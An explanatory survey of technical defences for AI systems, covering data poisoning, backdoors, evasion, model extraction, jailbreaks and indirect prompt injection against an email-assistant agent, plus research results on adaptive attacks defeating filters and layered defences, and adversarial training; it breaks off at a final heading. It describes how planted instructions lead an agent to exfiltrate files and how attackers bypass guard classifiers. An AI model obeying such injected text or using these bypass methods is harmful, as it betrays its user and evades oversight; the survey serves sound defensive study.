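# Technical Defences for AI Systems: Adversarial Robustness, Model Hardening, Anomaly Detection and Penetration Testing

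## What is attacked, by whom, and what counts as a defence

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. This suits tasks that are hard to reduce to rules, such as recognising a face or answering a letter, but it also exposes the model to attacks that leave its code unchanged. An attacker can look for inputs on which the model errs, or tamper with the examples from which it learns. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the ways of stopping them. The field predates the chatbots that are now its main subject. In 2004 researchers showed that spammers could evade the simple learned filters of the time, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method for misleading neural networks by calculating which small changes to an input will change the output most.

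*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the field's standard vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It leaves attacks on the underlying platform, such as a break-in using a stolen server password, to ordinary cybersecurity.

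Both AI systems and security tools that contain a model, such as malware detectors, need protecting. An AI system here means a model together with the application around it, the tools it can operate and the data it can reach. Someone attacking an AI system usually wants something from the system itself, such as a forbidden answer or a private file, whereas someone attacking a malware detector wants to get malware past it to the machine it protects.

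An email assistant can serve as the example for both. It is an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools, and it can read a user's mail, search her files and send messages in her name. A spam filter checks messages before they reach the mailbox. The filter is a much smaller learned model that only sorts harmful mail from harmless.

### Attacks by the moment they strike

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model by planting examples in its training data. For example, if a spam filter retrains on its users' verdicts, a spammer can open many accounts and mark his own spam as harmless. Language models are more exposed because their developers gather training text from all over the web. Some publishers of training datasets distribute only a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and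 replace their content.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns from planted training examples and that a trigger sets off. An assistant with a backdoor could handle mail correctly for months, then forward the whole inbox when it reads a certain phrase. The attacker has to corrupt the training and later deliver the trigger. Instead of corrupting someone else's training data, the attacker can also offer a trained model that already contains the backdoor. Researchers have found that some of these backdoors survive further training by the buyer.

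Evasion attacks take place once the model is in use. The attacker deliberately alters an input so that the model gets it wrong, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. For the spam filter, this means a phishing email reworded until the filter passes it. With images, researchers usually require that the change be unnoticeable to the human eye. A reworded phishing email must still fool its reader, and its link must still work. Criminals seem to need little mathematics to carry out these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which analysts examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

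Model extraction also happens during use, through queries. The attacker sends many inputs, records the outputs and uses them to work out the model's parameters or train a copy that behaves much like the original. The copy is usually a means to another attack, such as evasion, which the attacker can practise on it without the defender seeing the failed attempts. Researchers trained a substitute for Proofpoint's commercial email protection system and used what they learned from it to get past the real one. For the email assistant, extraction would threaten the spam filter first, because a small model with a yes-or-no output is far easier to imitate than a large language model.

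Jailbreaks and prompt injections also occur during use. Both are specific to language models, and people often confuse them.

### When the user attacks and when the user is the victim

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. If the owner of the mailbox coaxes her assistant into drafting a convincing scam letter, she is the attacker and the victim is whoever receives the letter. A universal jailbreak is a strategy that works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain, so an attacker does not need a new jailbreak for each request.

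In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a web page, an email or a file. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, among other systems. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. For the email assistant, the attacker is a stranger who sends a message. The owner does nothing careless when she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, but the assistant opens the stranger's message and follows the planted instructions to search her files and send what it finds to an outside address. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw worms, in which the hijacked assistant mails the same instructions to other people, whose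 assistants read them in turn.

Agents are vulnerable because of how they take in text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, describe an agent as working in a loop. It receives the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and the model produces a tool call, such as "open the latest message". The software runs the call and adds the result to the text that holds the instructions, and the model reads all of it before producing the next call. Markers separate the parts, but the model processes them as one sequence, and nothing in that process forces it to give a stranger's words in the message less authority than the instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that someone typed into a form field.

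Users often want a model to follow instructions it finds in a message, so a developer cannot simply forbid it to do so. For example, a user might ask her assistant to follow the steps in her landlord's email. Wang and colleagues criticise existing tests for mostly leaving out such tasks, which makes defences that work by ignoring whatever the agent reads look better than they are.

NIST divides the cases slightly differently. It classes a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack", an attack by the system's main user, and notes that an indirect injection can borrow jailbreak techniques. Some cases are borderline, as when a user pastes in a passage from a web page without noticing the instructions inside it. The defence still depends on who is attacking whom. To resist injection, a model should follow its user's words over all other text. Training it to do so gives little protection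 against a jailbreak, because the attack then comes from the user, whose words the model should distrust.

### Setting out a threat model

No defence works against every attacker, so a claim that a defence works needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have.

In the NIST taxonomy, an attacker may want to make the system unusable, to make it produce wrong or hostile results, to extract private information, or, with generative models, to enable misuse that the owner has tried to prevent. Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they see the model's internals, to black-box access, where they can only send inputs and read outputs, with grey-box cases in between. Testers assume white-box access even where it seems unrealistic, as with a commercial product whose developer guards the model, because a defence that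 holds against an attacker who sees everything should also hold against one who sees less. In contrast, most published attacks on agents assume only black-box access. This is true of 28 of the 37 papers on prompt injection that Wang and colleagues collected.

An attacker's access, meaning what they can interact with, is separate from their knowledge. A stranger may know exactly which model runs the assistant but be able to reach it only by post. Budget covers time, money and the number of attempts. A black-box attacker may not need many attempts, since recent methods can usually evade an image or text classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

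Here is how the four parts might read for two attackers of the email assistant:

| | A user who tries to jailbreak it | A stranger who sends a prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Text that the developer trained the model to refuse | The user's private files |
| Knowledge | Black-box: reads every reply | Black-box, and may see no reply at all |
| Access | Types to the model directly | Can only put text into the mailbox |
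| Budget | As many attempts as the provider allows before it closes the account | As many messages as the spam filter passes and the user fails to notice |

### Robustness and the numbers that report it

Robustness can be defined exactly once the threat model is specified. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input and $y$ the correct output for $x$. Let $A(x)$ be the set of all inputs that the attacker can turn $x$ into, including $x$ itself. The model is robust at $x$ if $f(x') = y$ for every $x'$ in $A(x)$. Its robustness over a test set is the share of inputs at which this condition holds, so it measures performance against the worst input in each $A(x)$. Ordinary accuracy measures average performance, as the share of normally occurring inputs that the model gets right.

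A filter can be highly accurate without being robust. Suppose that a tester has 1,000 phishing mails and that a phisher can word each of them in 100 equally harmful ways. The spam filter catches 99 of the wordings of every mail and misses one, so its accuracy over all 100,000 messages is 99%. Its robustness is 0%, because every mail has a wording that gets through. The phisher's chance of getting a mail through rises with the number of wordings he can try, from 1% for one chosen at random to 10% for ten different ones and 100% for all 100.

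The attack success rate therefore means little without knowing what it counts. It can be the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, or the share of targets on which the attacker reaches it at least once. For the filter above, a vendor could correctly report a rate of 1% per attempt or, for a phisher who tries everything, 100% per email.

Evaluating a detector also requires its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. A filter that blocks all mail has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Even a modest false positive rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If an office receives 10,000 messages a day and ten are malicious, a 1% rate quarantines about 100 harmless messages along with at most ten malicious ones.

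All this assumes that someone can write down $A(x)$ and recognise a correct output. For image classifiers, researchers settled both by convention, typically letting the attacker change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, observe that even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved, and they argue that language models present a harder one. The attacker may type anything, and whether a reply counts as harmful is partly a matter of opinion. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and many such judges count every reply that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even a harmless one. A defence that screens replies with the same judge would also score perfectly by construction. Rando and colleagues note a contrary view that jailbreaks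 may be the simpler problem in principle, since a language model only has to avoid certain behaviour whatever the context, while an image classifier must be able to give every possible answer when it is correct.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will bring it out. If so, making the behaviour rarer would not stop an attacker with unlimited prompts and time. But real attackers have limited resources, so a defence is worth having if it makes success take more effort than most of them will put in, even if its formal robustness is zero.

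### Kinds of defence, and why testing is not one of them

A defender of the email assistant can intervene in four places. First, she can harden the model itself, which means training or otherwise treating it so that attacks on it succeed less often. For example, she can show it planted instructions in training and reward it for carrying on with the user's task. Second, she can screen the traffic with a guard classifier, a second model that checks what goes into or comes out of the first and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Third, she can use anomaly detection, which learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, without examples of the attack. If the assistant has never written to more than five people in a day, for instance, writing to 300 would be flagged. Fourth, she can limit the assistant's powers, so that it cannot send a file to a new address until the user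 approves.

Hardening and screening are both meant to stop the deception, while limiting a system's powers reduces what an attacker gains when the deception works. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing systems on the assumption that it sometimes will, because current mitigations do not fully protect against prompt injection. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences for agents. Those that controlled the agent's actions could enforce strict boundaries, but often at up to three times the normal running cost or by refusing so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks. Defences that only processed text were cheap to run but failed against more sophisticated attacks. None of the eight combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed.

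Testing protects a system only through the decisions and repairs that follow, so it does not belong on this list of defences. The NIST taxonomy does include evaluation among its mitigations, because results can inform decisions about how far to trust a model and what to let it do. An AI penetration test is an authorised, scoped attempt to break a particular system, and it should end in reproducible findings and fixes. Red-teaming is a more open-ended search for any way to reach a harmful outcome. Either may find a message that makes the assistant leak files, but the message will keep working until someone changes the assistant.

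A test that finds no weaknesses leaves the assistant unchanged, and its value as evidence of safety depends on whether the testers designed their attacks for that defence or reused a fixed set that predates it. Vassilev and colleagues add that an evaluation captures a model's weaknesses at one moment and may understate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find.

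## Adaptive attackers, and why fixed tests mislead

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for attacks designed after the defence has been fully disclosed. A strong attacker, with plenty of computing power and a good general method, is not adaptive if the attack takes no account of the defence.

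One standard prompt injection attack adds a short string to the planted instruction and repeatedly swaps parts of the string for others that make the model more likely to obey. The result usually looks like gibberish, so a filter that flags improbable text will catch it, however long the attacker spends optimising the string. An adaptive attacker notes what the filter looks for and switches to a method that builds the string from readable text. When Zhan and colleagues did this, the filter flagged 1% of their attacks.

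Researchers call attackers adaptive whether they learn about a defence by reading a description of it or by watching how it responds. A phisher who doesn't know how a spam filter works can still notice which messages get through and reword the others.

### The argument against fixed tests

A static test tries a defence against a fixed set of attacks collected in advance. The argument against relying on one is that the defender must settle on a defence before anyone can attack it, while the attacker can find out how it works and keep trying. If all of this holds, a good score against old attacks puts no upper limit on how well new ones will do.

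Robustness depends on every input in $A(x)$, the set of inputs that the attacker can make from $x$, but a static test covers only some of them. The static attack success rate, measured as the share of targets broken, is therefore a lower bound on the true rate. A static rate of 1% is compatible with any true rate from 1% to 100%.

An adaptive test also tries only part of $A(x)$, so it too gives a lower bound, though usually a higher and more informative one. Sometimes it does worse than the fixed set. *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated adaptive test for agents, scored below the static attack against some weak defences because its rules required every new injection to differ from the ones it started with. An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents to resist injections, describes runs in which an adaptive attack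 never succeeded and so had no successes to learn from. The paper does not count these runs as evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to static attacks.

### How researchers learned this on image classifiers

An attacker with white-box access to an image classifier can calculate the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. By following the gradient in small steps, the attacker soon finds an adversarial example. Later defences seemed to stop this method. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples.

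Some of these defences contained a step that had no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so that the gradient changed with every calculation, or chained so many computations together that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. Where a step had no gradient, Athalye and colleagues ran the classifier as usual but calculated the gradient as if a similar, smooth step stood in its place. They averaged the gradient over many random draws for the randomised defences, and rewrote the problem in other variables to avoid the long chains. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

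They also listed signs that a defence did well only because the attack was weak. One is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, even though a white-box attacker has more information. Another is that the attack fails even when the attacker can change the image without limit.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen recent defences they tested, almost all of which had been evaluated this way. They found that researchers commonly reused attacks adapted to earlier defences without working out what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded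 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### Twelve defences for language models

Zhan and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test eight defences against indirect prompt injection. They ran the tests on 100 cases, using two agents built on small open models, and gave the attacker white-box access to both the agent and the defence. The attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases against every defence. A detector trained to recognise injections had flagged 61% of the original attacks, but it flagged only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

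Their results also show that a low attack success rate on a fixed test can say little about an agent's robustness. On the agent built on Llama 3, the original attacks succeeded in only 9% of cases with no defence, yet the adapted attacks succeeded in more than 50% with the defences in place. This suggests the 9% figure reflected weak attacks more than a strong agent. However, these models had only seven and eight billion parameters, and few attackers have white-box access to a commercial product.

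Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested more defences on much larger models. Nasr and colleagues include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked twelve defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection, in four classes:

- Prompting defences add instructions, marks or reminders to the text that the model reads. The study covered Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO.
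- Training defences teach the model to withstand known attacks. These were Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Filters use a separate model to screen text. These were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. These were Data Sentinel and MELON.

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works, and uses the promising ones to propose more. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. They used gradients against RPO only, because they consider gradient methods still unreliable for text. The reinforcement-learning attack gave an attacking model five attempts per session, then updated its parameters to favour whatever had scored well. In the search attack, a language model rewrote the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries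 per scenario. For the human attack, more than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence. They checked the successes by hand, because the reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes found texts that scored well without defeating the defence.

The original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and in every case the researchers tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, they made the model perform the attacker's task instead of the assigned one with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with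 no defence.

Nasr and colleagues tested the defences against prompt injection in agents using AgentDojo, a suite of simulated office and travel tasks in which the agent reads text containing planted instructions. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded, first with AgentDojo's standard attack text and then with the search attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
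|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

On GPT-5 Mini, the attack success rate in the static test was 0% in every row, including the one with no defence, so the test could not show whether any defence helped. Nasr and colleagues also report a static rate of about 1% for the prompting defences, but they measured it with Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, a model that already resists the standard attack. The search attack raised the rate to 99%.

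The defences made some difference. PIGuard limited the search attack's success rate to 71% on Gemini, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this.

The search method was the same in every row, and the language model that rewrote the texts did much of the tailoring that researchers once did by hand. This qualifies the view of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

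People still did better than the search attack. In the 29 scenarios that allowed a comparison, at least one participant succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

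The results of the same competition look much less alarming when counted per attempt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded when MELON protected the model, compared with 11.1% without it. MELON made working attacks harder to find, but participants still got 69 injections past it across the models in the competition.

### How far the premises hold

The clearest evidence on repeated attempts comes from *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Its 21 scenarios include some where the defender assesses a vendor or can see another user's password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender, in 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw all the earlier replies, while the defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones.

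In the first round, the attackers won no battles against Claude or GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds, they had won 7.9% against Claude, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Across all three defenders, their success rate was 0.3% after one round, 5.1% after five, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after 15, and it was still rising. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%, which they later revised. Even the first-round attacks were newly written for the scenario, so the increase over later rounds measures what further attempts and feedback add.

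More attempts would produce more successes even if the attacker learned nothing. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts, Jain and colleagues gave two groups of attackers the same 15 attempts but let only one group see what had happened in earlier ones. Attackers with this memory won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none. The experiment was small and covered three scenarios, and the true win rate without memory could be as high as 10%, but the results suggest that most of the danger in repeated attempts comes from learning from failures.

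A tight enough limit on attempts would therefore help. When the search attack succeeded in the AgentDojo tests, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries to do so for the first time, depending on the model and the defence. A cap of 1,000 queries per user would hardly slow such an attacker. A cap of ten would stop most of these attacks but also annoy ordinary users.

The stranger who writes to someone's email assistant faces a tighter limit, since he may see no replies and every message could give him away. He can get around this by buying the same assistant, practising on his own account and sending only the finished message. Jain and colleagues measured how well such an attack might carry over. When they replayed successful sequences of inputs, 67% of trials succeeded against the model the sequences had originally worked on, compared with 12% against other models. The stranger therefore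 has good reason to find out which model his victim uses. This gap also helps explain why fixed test sets go out of date, because an attack collected from one model often fails on another with different weaknesses.

A defender that keeps the earlier conversation in memory is also harder for attackers to learn from. In a further experiment, a defender with this memory lost 31% of battles, compared with 57% for one that started afresh each time. In both cases, the attackers' instructions were written for a defender without memory. With instructions suited to a continuing conversation, attackers won only 15% of battles. An email assistant that treats every message as the start of a new conversation lacks this advantage.

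Computer security has a long-standing rule that a system should stay safe even if the attacker knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues follow this rule, and the results for MELON show how much secrecy helps. This defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the same actions appear. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any knowledge of this check and in 95% with full knowledge. The participants in the competition did not know which defences they faced, or even the real names of the models, and they still beat every challenge.

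Hiding how a defence reacts to an attack may protect it more than hiding its design. Nasr and colleagues' search attack on filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which showed whether it was getting closer to success. A vendor can withhold that score, so the success rates above 90% against filters apply to a better-informed attacker than many products would face.

The defender moves first in any single attack, but vendors can repair a defence once they learn that someone has broken it. How much this helps depends on how soon they find out. They may notice a public jailbreak within days, while a prompt injection used quietly against a few mailboxes may go undetected for much longer. The repaired defence is then a new fixed target, and its success against the old attack doesn't show that it would withstand an attacker who adapts to the repair.

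### Unlimited computing power and single defences

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests with such an attacker show only that an attack is possible. Engineers in other areas of security also ask about the work factor, the effort needed to break a system, because attackers want a return on what they spend. An attack that breaks one model on the first attempt and another on the tenth has a 100% success rate against both, although the second takes ten times as many attempts.

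Ehghaghi and colleagues measured effort as the number of arithmetic operations an attack needs before it works on half of a set of harmful requests. Against an open model with seven billion parameters, a gradient attack needed about 400 trillion operations, while an attack that used ready-made templates needed 23 trillion. Against a version with half a billion parameters, the gradient attack needed 20 times fewer operations, but the template attack needed only 2.8 times fewer. Making a sophisticated attack harder achieves little while an easier one still works, so a defender who wants to claim a high work factor has to look for the successful attack that needs the least effort. Someone again has to search for it with the defence in mind.

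Nasr and colleagues reply that they set out to learn whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as in encryption, where an attack would need more computing power than current technology can deliver. But they would not call a defence secure if an attacker can break it in a few days on graphics processors, or in 24 hours on a cluster.

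This rebuts the claim that the defences are secure, but it leaves open whether they deter attackers. The number of queries an attack needs gives some indication. The standard gradient method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce one short string, whereas the search attack usually succeeded in about a hundred or fewer. An individual could manage that, though each query required one large model to write the next attempt and another to score it. The defences are more likely to deter the reinforcement-learning attacks, which ran 32 sessions per case and also trained a model.

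Another limitation is that the study tested most of the defences separately, whereas a real product may combine several. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also worked against combined filters, but they give no separate figures, and they still recommend filters as a useful obstacle to unsophisticated attackers. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested combinations in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*. Conventional attacks had a 0% success rate against their layered defence, but an attack that dealt with the layers one by one succeeded 71% of the time. Such an attacker benefits from knowing which layer blocked an attempt, so McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues advise vendors to make all refusals look alike and take equally long. They also advise vendors to keep the models in their filters separate from any that the public can obtain and practise on.

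The results do not extend to every type of defence. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar divide. Its adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets across nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The case against static tests applies to all defences, but the very high success rates for adaptive attacks come mainly from defences in which a model has to judge the text.

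### Static tests on recent models

Static tests have become even less informative as models have improved. *AutoDojo* reports that the static attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time without any defence, so any defence added to that model will appear to work almost perfectly. Adaptive attacks had substantial success rates against most of the defences that had stopped the static attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that static attacks rarely succeeded against defences including PIGuard and MELON over 420 cases, while adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time. The adaptive figure overstates the average because it comes from 40 cases that the researchers had picked for being vulnerable.

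Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Even injections that people wrote for a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To test whether the problem was solved, Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker at Google DeepMind, made up of teams of agents that try out injections, post notes for each other and can look up the best attempts so far. It found successful injections against even the most robust models they tested, and it succeeded markedly more often when more capable models did the attacking. The researchers had switched off the protections that surround Gemini in products, so the results apply only to the models themselves.

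The attacker's goal in these tests was a randomly chosen and usually harmless action, such as recording a health measurement while the user was booking a tutor. This probably makes the attack easier, since a model that would refuse to send off a password may still save a blood-pressure reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model keeps to its user's instructions when it cannot rely on recognising harm. They also point out that routine tasks can add up to a harmful result, as when listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals amounts to a ransomware attack.

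Few outsiders can repeat adaptive tests when a new model comes out. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers withhold their attack code or attacking models for fear of misuse. They found only one reproducible open-source attacker, and it rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models. A buyer who wants to check a vendor's claim therefore has to build an attacker, hire human attackers, or settle for a static test.

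## Adversarial training and certified robustness

Even a thorough adaptive test covers only the attacks that someone tried. A model that has withstood every attack tried so far has empirical robustness. Certified robustness requires a proof that no attack within a stated set can work, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A buyer could then check the proof instead of developing attacks to test the model.

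Both ideas can be defined exactly for image classifiers, where researchers have agreed on the set $A(x)$ of inputs open to the attacker. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as horse, ship and truck. Each photograph has 1,024 pixels with three colour values apiece. The attacker may usually change each value by up to 8 steps out of 255, which researchers write as an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The symbol ℓ∞ means that the limit applies to the largest single change, however many values the attacker alters.

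A classifier's true robustness lies between the lower limit set by a proof and the upper limit set by an attack. RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened image classifiers, includes a small network from 2020 that provably classifies 32.24% of the test images correctly under any allowed change. The ranking's standard attack left 32.64% correct, so the true figure is between the two. This network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94.78% for an ordinary classifier on the same list. Most entries have no such proof, so their attack results are only upper limits.

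### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training hardens a model by attacking it during training and correcting it on the images that fool it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for a change from the allowed set $S$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing parameters that keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss were close to zero for every image, no allowed change could fool the model.

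In one training step on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse, the training program first shifts every colour value by a random amount within the limit of 8. It then calculates the gradient and moves each value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss, returning any value that passes the limit to the limit. After seven rounds of these moves, the picture still looks like a horse, but the model is much more likely to misclassify it. The program then adjusts the model's parameters as in ordinary training, using the altered picture and the label "horse". Researchers call the search projected gradient descent (PGD), where "projected" refers to putting the values back within the limit.

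Both halves of the step are approximations. Danskin's theorem implies that adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss on the worst image also reduces the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily. To check the search, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different images with almost the same loss, and none found a much worse one. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients would do much better than PGD. The runs are good evidence, but they don't rule out a rare and much more harmful change that the search missed.

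Adversarial training generates examples inside the training loop so that they always target the model in its current state. Adding a precomputed collection to the training data would take far less computation, but it fails because each example exploits a weakness of one particular model. Training on the example removes that weakness but also moves the boundaries between the classes. The worst image within the limit is then a different one, which the collection lacks. Mądry and colleagues discuss a defence that trained on examples made for other networks, and point out that PGD can still reliably fool the resulting model.

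The search for adversarial examples also has to be strong. A faster version takes one large gradient step instead of several small ones. Networks trained against it at the 8/255 limit learned to handle the narrow range of images it produces, but had no robustness against PGD. The same can happen with text. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), spam classifiers built on language models never reached the robustness target after training against a weak random attack, whatever their size.

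Robust classification also requires a larger network, because the boundary between two classes must avoid the whole neighbourhood of every image. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class. Their large network trained this way correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. RobustBench lists a model from this work at 44.04% accuracy under attack, so years of better attacks have lowered the figure by less than two points. Accuracy has fallen to 1.35% or less for four other listed defences, from 2019 and 2020.

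### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench's standard test is AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists them as two versions of PGD; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model; and Square Attack, which needs only black-box access. AutoAttack computes new adversarial examples for every model, so it is much harder to pass than a fixed set of images. But it is not adaptive, because it isn't designed around the particular defence. RobustBench therefore has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved.

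In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The attack fooled it on about one in five of the images it otherwise got right. The ordinary classifier on the list fell from 94.78% to zero.

The second entry shows why the extra column matters. It is the leading model with an added step, called MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. This step raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. An adaptive attack then bypassed it with the smooth substitute that Athalye and colleagues had used, and accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's score.

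In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report 95.76% accuracy on unaltered images and 74.97% under AutoAttack. They measured these figures themselves, and the model does not appear in the April ranking. It is a vision transformer, a different network design from the leading entries. Their smaller model reached 71.31% under AutoAttack, a larger version reached 72.17%, and the smaller one trained three times as long reached 72.52%. The record 74.97% required both the larger model and five times the training.

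These gains require a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They built the model that now leads the ranking, and trained it on 300 million synthetic images. They also used many smaller training runs to estimate how robustness grows with model size and the amount and quality of the data. They predicted that robustness would level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. Their best model had used a little over $10^{21}$, roughly a billion times fewer. Debenedetti (2024), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, similarly found that extra computing power helps adversarial training less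 than ordinary training.

These forecasts extrapolate from the methods of 2024, and a more efficient method could beat them. Better training cannot remove the predicted ceiling of 90%, however, because some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits, even though every colour value stays within the limit. A model that correctly rejects the original label is then marked wrong. A small group of people tested by Bartoldson and colleagues also labelled only about 90% of attacked images correctly.

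### The price in ordinary accuracy

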